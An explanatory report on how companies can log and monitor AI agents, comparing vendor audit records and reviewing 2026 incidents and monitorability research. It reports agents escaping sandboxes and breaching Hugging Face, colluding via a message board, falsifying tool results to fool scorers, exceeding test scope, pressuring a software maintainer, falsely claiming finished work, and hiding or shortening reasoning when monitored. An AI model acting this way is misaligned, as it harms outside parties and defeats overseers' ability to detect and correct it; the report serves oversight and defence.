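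Microsoft's unified audit log records Copilot Cowork's prompts and responses, along with references to the Microsoft 365 files the agent used and their sensitivity labels. The text of each conversation is also stored in the employee's mailbox, where lawyers and investigators can search it with the tools they use for email and prevent its deletion during a case. The same search covers scheduled prompts, uploaded files and documents the agent created.

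This is a good record of work that stays inside Microsoft 365. If an employee asked Copilot Cowork to compare invoices stored in OneDrive, an auditor could find the request, the invoices Cowork used and the report it produced. The record seems less complete for work elsewhere. Microsoft's examples of typical audit events include the start of a browser task but not the pages the agent visited or the buttons it pressed. If the agent corrected the ledger through a supplier's website, the auditor would probably need the website's log to find out what changed.

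### The products side by side

The table compares the records each vendor describes. "Not stated" means the vendor's guide doesn't specify whether the product keeps the record, though it may. The entries for Anthropic are based on its documentation as of October and November 2026.

| Product and record | Prompts and outputs | Tool calls | File access | On by default | Retention | Plan required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
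| Cowork and Claude Code on a laptop, Compliance API | Yes, as text | Yes, with text results | Through tool calls only | No | Six years, or the customer's own period; at most 30 days with HIPAA settings | Enterprise |
| Cowork on web or mobile, Compliance API | Yes, as text | Yes, with text results | Through tool calls only | No, the API needs switching on | No default period | Enterprise |
| Cowork, OpenTelemetry | Optional on desktop, never on web or mobile | Name, outcome and duration | Connected folders; file paths are optional on desktop | No | The customer decides | Team or Enterprise |
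| Claude audit logs | No | No | Uploads only | Not stated | Exports cover 180 days | Enterprise |
| Agents built on the Claude Platform, Compliance API | No | No | File creation and downloads | No | Six years | Claude Platform |
| ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI Compliance Platform | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30 days | Enterprise or Edu |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, Purview | Yes | Some, such as the start of a browser task | References to Microsoft 365 files | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

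The products differ least on prompts and outputs, which all three vendors make available to at least some business customers, and more on actions. This is a problem for agents, because an agent can misdirect a payment while the conversation about it may look entirely normal. The usual reason for the gap is probably that these compliance tools were first built for chat, where the conversation was nearly all there was to record.

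Anthropic and OpenAI provide content records only on their larger business plans, so a small company using a capable agent may have only metadata to investigate with.

### Do new features come out before their logs?

Cowork's six months without a transcript might have been an isolated lapse. Anthropic's release notes make it possible to check, because they give dates both for the release of a feature to business customers and for its first appearance in the Compliance API:

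- Claude Code joined the business plans on 20 August 2025, and transcripts of its sessions on laptops followed on 11 August 2026, almost a year later.
- The Excel add-in reached Team and Enterprise customers in beta on 24 November 2025. Its transcripts followed on 26 August 2026, after nine months.
- The Chrome extension reached the same customers in beta on 18 December 2025, with transcripts on 18 September 2026, also after nine months.
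- Cowork on the web and mobile began its rollout on 7 July 2026, and transcripts followed on 3 August, after just under four weeks.

The last delay may have been even shorter for companies, since the rollout began with individual subscribers. In October the order reversed, with API access to the records coming before the product's general release. Anthropic merged chat and Cowork into a single product, and the Compliance API began returning the merged conversations in beta on 8 October. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced general availability for Enterprise customers on 23 October.

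For most of 2026, Anthropic released agent features to companies well before it could supply their transcripts. The delays then shrank, and at least one feature launched with its logging ready. The later features may have been easier to log because Anthropic had already built the session records and the features ran partly on its own servers. It is too early to tell if the improvement will last, so customers should still check whether transcripts are available for each new feature.

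Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is weaker evidence for the claim. Its prompts and responses reach the audit log, and its interactions appear in Purview's activity explorer. But they don't appear in the "Apps and agents" dashboard or on the AI observability page, which, judging by their names, are where someone looking for agents would most likely go. An administrator who checks only the dashboard could conclude that nobody in the company uses Copilot Cowork. Microsoft's guide gives no dates, so we can't tell from it how long this gap has lasted or whether the audit log was ready at launch. The guide does show that a new agent can have a basic log before the vendor's monitoring screens include it.

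OpenAI's help page gives no launch dates for agent features, so it can't be used for a similar test. According to the page, OpenAI released a new conversation log system on 5 March 2026 and planned to remove the old one on 5 June. A customer that hadn't moved its integrations by then could have stopped receiving conversation records, even if its employees used ChatGPT exactly as before.

A customer's security team may not see a log for a while after a vendor produces it, because most teams work in another company's monitoring product. Veloso (2026), in *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams*, reported on 2 October that the security vendor TrendAI had added Cowork and Claude Code sessions to its platform, more than seven weeks after they first appeared in the Compliance API. TrendAI's customers can now compare a transcript with what the laptop, the network and the login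 system recorded at the same time. OpenAI's help page separately lists the partners that support its new conversation logs and those still working on it.

### What happens if nobody changes the settings

If a company buys Claude's Enterprise plan and keeps the default settings, its employees can use Cowork on their laptops from the first day, but the company has almost no central record of what the agent does. The Compliance API is off, so Anthropic captures no transcripts of those sessions for the company to retrieve. OpenTelemetry sends no data because nobody has entered a destination.

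Some of Anthropic's defaults are more cautious. Cowork is off by default in organisations with HIPAA settings, and cloud sessions are off by default on the Enterprise plan. Employees can't give a connector (a link to an outside service) standing permission to make changes unless an owner allows it.

The Team plan turns on cloud sessions by default, and Anthropic is making "Automatically approve" the starting mode for new tasks, although owners can turn both off. Team customers cannot buy the Compliance API without changing plans. The agent may therefore act with fewer human checks in companies that are also less able to reconstruct what it did.

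On the Enterprise plan, only the organisation's Primary Owner can switch on the Compliance API. Ordinary administrators can't open the page where the setting is. A head of security who is responsible for investigating incidents may therefore have to ask someone else, perhaps in procurement or IT, to start the recording.

*Visibility*, a lesson in Anthropic's course for administrators, tells companies to set up their records before employees get access, because nobody can fill in missing records later. The lesson also says that a company with no current or planned process for reviewing the records can leave the Compliance API off, since unread records aren't a control, as long as it writes down what would make it reconsider.

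That is true of routine supervision, but it is a weak reason to leave the API off, because an investigator may need a transcript that nobody had reason to read when the agent made it. If the company finds in December that somebody altered invoice 1187 in June, it needs the June transcript, and switching on the API in December won't produce it. The better argument for leaving the API off is that transcripts are sensitive. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them, so a company that collects six years of transcripts has to protect them for six years.

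## What happened when agents misbehaved where monitoring was missing or weak?

A transcript helps only if someone reads it in time to act. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted against real companies or people during tests. Their accounts mostly show where the agents ran, what the logs contained, who noticed the behavior and how long that took.

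Oversight can fail in three ways. If an action leaves no record, the organisation needs more logging. If a record exists but nobody reads it, more logging won't help. If somebody reads it too late to prevent the damage, the organisation needed a faster response or a person with the authority to stop the agent.

All of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where testers asked a model to break into a practice target. They switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model could do without them. An agent reconciling invoices works under very different conditions, so the incidents are better evidence about records and monitors than about how office agents usually behave.

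### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact non-public information.

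The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for ways to cheat. They could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they began leaving each other messages there.

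Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

The breach began on 11 July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble on at least three occasions.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
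|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
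| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the breach on 20 July |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the responders had a record and roughly the right explanation for it. A fuller log probably wouldn't have changed the decision to let the test run, but a rule about when to stop a test might have. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. The complaint is fair, because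 other organisations could learn a lot from how the staff made that decision.

The repair in early July was also based on an incomplete reading of the evidence. Responders withdrew the agents' shared login and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Within two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again, and they soon had a new message board running. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. If they had read the messages, they might have cut the agents off from the package service altogether, as OpenAI did after 19 July.

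Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach began, and concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had started to attack. OpenAI took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the slow response put the monitoring itself at risk.

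OpenAI and Hugging Face connected OpenAI's agents to the breach at Hugging Face by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

### The monitor that wasn't watching

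OpenAI already used monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research work such as these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

The estimate is plausible because the agents reasoned so frankly that a monitor wouldn't have needed much subtlety to flag them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something the testers hadn't intended. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

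Still, OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight and doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on other tests. A page to responders on 10 July would also have helped only if it had got a better response than the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, a rule that may matter as much as the monitor.

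The agents were no substitute for monitoring. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to other agents' behaviour, but none in which an agent tried. Some had concluded that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A company that runs several agents should therefore not assume that one will report another.

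Most companies would have less evidence than OpenAI had, because records such as Claude Code's telemetry omit the model's thinking. A customer investigating a similar incident would have to rely mainly on the agent's actions. In the OpenAI tests, the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning, but they falsified some records of their actions.

### Gaps and false entries

None of the published incidents is a pure case of a missing record. The closest is the set of gaps that Wijk and colleagues found in about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because sandboxes had reset, and some ended early. Together, the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had also exchanged files through outside services, and a copy of the message board could not include those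 exchanges.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. An auditor trying to tell whether an agent acted before or after an approval would have the same problem.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified tool results to fool an automated scorer that it wrongly believed would read the transcript. The cases that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparation for them was visible in the same transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

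OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But transcripts that OpenAI supplied contain falsified results, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Its monitors may read from a different source, though this isn't clear from either report. That uncertainty gives buyers another reason to keep the recording software out of the agent's reach.

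The transcripts were hard to review. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. They found errors in its work and suspect that it described the agents' conduct too charitably. Nobody could have read that much by hand in the time, so an organisation that plans to check the logs if something goes wrong should decide beforehand who or what will check them.

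OpenAI also had much earlier evidence that it didn't read until after the incident. Its training records showed that, in one of the runs that produced the research model, the model increasingly probed the systems around it, and training sometimes rewarded this. The agents wrote out their reasoning at the time, so a monitor reading it might have warned OpenAI before anyone ran the model on ExploitGym.

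### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four took place in tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

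Anthropic had transcripts of the incidents all along. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that it should have included. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unrecognised for about seven months.

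This is the clearest case of a record that nobody read. Coverage was also partly to blame, because Anthropic's list of tests with internet access was incomplete, so its search left out some transcripts. In response, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

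Anthropic could have run the initial scan during the tests. Claude was not supposed to have internet access, so a single successful connection to a public address would have been enough reason to stop and investigate.

### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models in virtual machines in its own research environment. It had deliberately given them access to the open internet, to match what a human attacker would have. Over 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

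In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant rather than on any technical barrier.

AISI had transcripts of the runs but was not monitoring them live. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Automated scans and expert reading then found the rest of the 19 actions.

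Once AISI had the alert, it responded much faster than OpenAI did. The delay came before the alert, while the agent was dealing with real people and nobody at AISI was reading its transcript. A live monitor would have had up to three days to notice the behaviour, and AISI accepts that one could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had introduced real-time monitoring, tightened control of internet access and changed how it designs tests.

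### Where isolation or permissions mattered more

Better observability would have helped in all of these incidents, but it wasn't always the best remedy. In Anthropic's case, the tests needed no internet connection, so checking the network settings before the first run would have been easier and safer than reading transcripts afterwards. A monitor would have been a useful second check in case somebody got the settings wrong.

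OpenAI's agents needed software packages but not a shared place to leave files for one another, so tighter permissions on the package service could have prevented the original message board from forming. OpenAI now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open a route to the outside. It has also expanded its monitoring. Network controls and monitoring are both needed partly because agents can act quickly. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several of its systems in under 13 hours, so someone who checked a monitor once a day might have noticed too late.

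AISI had a harder choice because it wanted its agents to have internet access, and removing that access would have changed what the test measured. When an agent needs a permission to do its job, the remaining options are to narrow the permission and to monitor how the agent uses it. Similarly, the invoice agent has to be able to change the ledger, so somebody should monitor those changes, but it doesn't need permission to send payments.

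In a later analysis of its incident, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Monitoring alone can meet that standard only if it can block an action before it takes effect. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* against relying only on detection after the fact.

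The harness also seems to affect how an agent behaves. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the harness and standing instructions that customers get with Codex, its coding agent. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level with the simpler instructions typical of research tests. OpenAI also tested Codex's "auto-review" feature, which uses a second model to check risky requests before they run. On records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results suggest that moving a model from a commercial product to a bare research setup can remove restraints on its behaviour as well as people's ability to observe it.

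### Why the incidents don't give a rate

AISI's figures come closest to a rate. Agents went beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. But these runs all used one kind of challenge, with open internet access and some safeguards off. In a number of them, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind. The percentages therefore can't predict how often an agent will misbehave in an office.

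Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be even less informative. The search covered a wide range of work, much of it unrelated to cybersecurity, and looked only for incidents of "similar or worse severity," which leaves out lesser misconduct. Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible check, but four cases are too few to show how many others the search might miss. OpenAI selected most of its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents misbehaved in some other way.

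The more serious difficulty is that nobody can count the incidents that never came to light. The incidents described here surfaced because a service crashed, traffic looked strange, a victim went public or a company decided to search its files. An agent that quietly changed a figure in a ledger might not be caught in any of these ways. Organisations that keep and search transcripts will also tend to find more incidents than those that keep none, so a simple count could make the most careful organisations look the worst.

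Companies also decide much of what they publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September with six reports of concerning behaviour, describes a voluntary reporting scheme. European law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins once a model is on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

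Published incidents also leave out most of the cases where monitoring worked, because a company often has nothing to announce when a monitor stops an agent early. Live monitoring was missing or weak in the cases that went furthest, but the published record is incomplete, so it can't be used to measure how much monitoring reduces harm. To measure that, researchers have to plant misbehaviour and count how much of it a monitor catches.

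## How much can a monitor catch, and does the choice of model or vendor change it?

OpenAI ran tests of roughly this kind for *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers put agents in situations where they could establish what an agent had done, gave a monitor some of the evidence, and counted how often the monitor reached the right answer. They ran 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

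### How the tests work

Researchers can't look inside a model to see why it chose an answer, so OpenAI designed tasks that let them find out in other ways.

Some tasks are impossible to do honestly, such as a programming problem with a time limit that no honest solution can meet. If the agent's program passes the checks anyway, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should notice. In a more realistic task, an agent works on a copy of OpenAI's own code and is told to do an ordinary job and also to sabotage something. The monitor doesn't see the sabotage instruction.

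Other tasks were maths or physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts listed the theorems that could solve each problem. Whenever the agent answered correctly, the monitor had to find one of those theorems in the evidence.

OpenAI also ran controlled experiments in which some agents got a multiple-choice question and others got the same question with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. Suppose agents choose the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of those choices, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets a perfect sensitivity score. This standard is lenient because the hint may influence more choices than that minimum. In OpenAI's example, the hint actually accounted for 80 of the 85 points, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the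 influenced answers and still get a perfect score.

The overall score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of the target behaviour that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of everything else that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one with 99% on both rates scores about 0.98.

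Accuracy, the more familiar measure, would be misleading here because misbehaviour is rare. If 10 of an invoice agent's 10,000 corrections were improper, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate but have a g-mean² of 0.

A monitor with a good g-mean² can still create a lot of work for reviewers. One with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 99% scores 0.89, but on the same 10,000 corrections it would flag about 100 proper ones along with 9 of the 10 improper ones. OpenAI reports, anecdotally, that false alarms haven't been a big bottleneck when it monitors its own use of Codex, but it didn't calibrate the study's monitors on ordinary traffic.

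### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In most of the study, the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting. Its performance was middling when it could read only an agent's actions (the tool calls, what they returned and the final answer), significantly better when it could read only the chain of thought, and best when it could read both.

Companies that buy agents often have only the weaker evidence, since the records they get leave out the model's thinking.

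*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in small models that run the same layers several times before producing each word. In several examples, more looping shortened the final answer, which no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced it, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning text still mentioned the cue, but a monitor that read only the answer would have missed it.

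How much a monitor can catch also depends on how much the agent writes. In OpenAI's study, scores were low when the chain of thought was short and generally rose with its length. If a product lets customers set the reasoning effort, a company that lowers it to save money may also give its monitor less to read.

Even with the full reasoning, monitors missed some things. When a tool was broken or a file was missing, agents sometimes claimed to have finished the job, and some of these lies left no trace in the reasoning. The researchers think such a lie is simple enough for a model to tell without working it out in writing. Monitors were also very bad at noticing when an agent had changed its judgement of a personal dispute to please the user. An invoice agent could similarly claim to have checked an invoice it couldn't open, or accept a manager's guess about which figure was wrong.

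The study compared models from several companies, but only on tasks without tools. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best combination of a high score and short reasoning, followed by GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score when monitors read its reasoning, but monitors did relatively well with it when they had only its answers. The best model to monitor can therefore depend on what the customer is able to see. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading other OpenAI models, and every model in the comparison is now about a year old or older.

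### The monitorability tax

A large model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI tested whether this makes large models harder to monitor. It trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing power as the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. At the same level of ability in maths, science and coding, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but the smaller model took more computing power to run.

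OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax" and uses the term for both the extra computing power and a small loss of ability. The example below shows the difference with invented figures. Its prices are per token, which is how vendors usually charge.

| Option | Reasoning per invoice | Price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 invoices | Invoices handled correctly | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
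| Large model, low effort | 1,000 tokens | $10 | $10 | 900 | 0.50 |
| Large model, higher effort | 2,000 tokens | $10 | $20 | 920 | 0.60 |
| Small model, high effort | 10,000 tokens | $2 | $20 | 900 | 0.80 |

Suppose the agent makes 20 improper corrections and the monitor raises almost no false alarms, so its score is close to the share it catches. The monitor would catch about 10 with the large model at low effort, 12 with the large model at higher effort and 16 with the small model.

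A company that moves from the large model at low effort to the small one pays $10 more, which is the tax measured in extra computing. It gets the same quality of work and catches 6 more improper corrections. But a company willing to spend $20 could instead have kept the large model and let it reason longer. Compared with that option, the small model gets 20 more invoices wrong, which is the tax measured in lost ability, and the monitor catches 4 more improper corrections. If each ordinary mistake takes $15 of a clerk's time to fix, the small model is worth choosing when an undetected improper correction costs more than $75 on average. The monitor would also have five times as much reasoning to read, which makes it more expensive to run.

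The size of the effect is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. OpenAI also tested the models on the same kinds of problems they had trained on, so a small model might lose more ability on unfamiliar work. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which can be long when a model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Newer models can do more without writing it down

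The 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. This finding came from two training runs and is not in the abstract of the ICML version.

OpenAI's later work, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), is less reassuring. It reports that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning text contains. The researchers call these imperfect proxies for monitorability but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link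 between predicting text well and reasoning without writing.

This is another reason for buyers to consider a smaller model, which will usually be worse at predicting text. But size alone isn't a reliable guide, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

AISI has found a similar decline in the models it tests before release. In their December report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes.

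Those times are estimates of difficulty, and maths problems aren't directly comparable to office work. Still, changing the bank account number on an invoice takes very little reasoning, so a capable model could probably make that change improperly without writing anything revealing. AISI considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models do this without being told to. It also found that recent models evade monitors that read only their actions more often than earlier models.

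Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. A company that mentions its monitor in an agent's standing instructions might therefore have less reasoning to monitor.

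The decline seems to differ between developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. OpenAI reported that Astra could control its reasoning text substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this control for Claude Mythos 5.1 over an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for reasoning length, but described Argon as harder to monitor than its past models.

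All three companies now publish how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor, but each tested its own models, and their tasks and measures differ. A buyer can use the figures, with some care, to compare successive models from one vendor, but not to compare vendors.

### Full text, a summary or nothing

A customer's monitor can use a model's reasoning only if the vendor provides it. When OpenAI looked for other companies' models to test in late 2025, it could use only those whose API showed the full reasoning. This ruled out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose APIs showed only summaries. Anthropic's API had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning, so customers who moved to Claude 4 could see less of the model's reasoning than before.

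| What the deployer can read | Examples |
|---|---|
| Full text | Open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B; Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the API |
| A summary | Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Claude 4 models through the API, as of late 2025 |
| Nothing | Compliance API transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code; Claude Code's telemetry |

The last row concerns records more than models, since an employee may see some of an agent's reasoning on screen while it works.

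OpenAI's study didn't test a monitor that reads summaries, so its results don't show how useful a summary would be. A summary probably helps, because it may mention a plan that the actions don't reveal. But it could easily omit one odd sentence out of several thousand words.

Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for vendors to withhold the full text. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that doesn't appear in the answer. They gave all three companies only a "partial" mark for outside access to reasoning and technical design. They propose giving access to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the labs. METR has already received raw reasoning from participating developers, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment. Such access would help verify vendors' claims, but a company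 using an agent to reconcile invoices wouldn't qualify for it.

A deployer can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and keep all of the model's reasoning. In the 2025 comparison, the Kimi and DeepSeek models were about as monitorable as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for a given length of reasoning. A deployer could therefore have monitored them about as well as OpenAI could monitor some of its own models, at least on tasks without tools.

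Full access also lets a deployer check the quality of the reasoning text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) provide a prompt that any capable model can use to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A drop in either score after an update would be a useful warning. The method measures a model's normal behaviour, so they recommend separate tests for models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

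### What can a deployer monitor when only the provider has the reasoning?

The deployer can still see the agent's actions and, unlike the provider, knows which bank account belongs to the supplier, who may approve a payment and what the purchase order said. A simple rule that compares each new account number with the supplier's file would catch an improper change even if the model wrote little or nothing about it.

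Comparing an agent's claims with its log can also expose some lies that leave no trace in its reasoning. If an agent claims to have compared 400 invoices with their purchase orders, but the log shows that it opened only 350 purchase orders, the deployer can tell that something is wrong without seeing the reasoning. Misconduct is harder to catch when the action looks normal and only the motive is improper, such as when an agent chooses one plausible correction over another to hide an earlier mistake.

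A company could ask the agent to explain each correction, or question it afterwards. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The questions improved monitoring, especially when the agent had originally reasoned very little, and they require no extra computation until somebody needs to look more closely. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the agent's answer, without the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in their answers but reveal more in their reasoning. A customer who sees only the answers would therefore get the smaller benefit.

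Another option is to rely on the provider's monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all the tool-using work Astra does for customers, and this monitoring takes significant computing power. This is an advantage over a vendor that doesn't monitor, because OpenAI can read the full reasoning. But its monitor won't have a customer's approval rules, and the overview doesn't mention whether OpenAI tells customers what it flags, so a buyer should ask whether they would be warned and how quickly.

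When only the provider can read the reasoning, a customer who pays the monitorability tax for longer reasoning is mostly helping the provider's monitor. The customer's own monitor may gain little, so the money may be better spent on checking the agent's actions.

### How much can a buyer gain?

Letting a monitor read the agent's full reasoning probably brings the largest gain. In OpenAI's study, this improved monitoring substantially in almost every setting. A buyer can get this gain by running an open-weight model, if one is good enough for the job, or by choosing a provider that monitors the reasoning and reports what it finds. Setting the agent to reason for longer then improves monitoring further.

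The choice between models is less clear because the more monitorable model may also misbehave more often. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that a monitor with full access does significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

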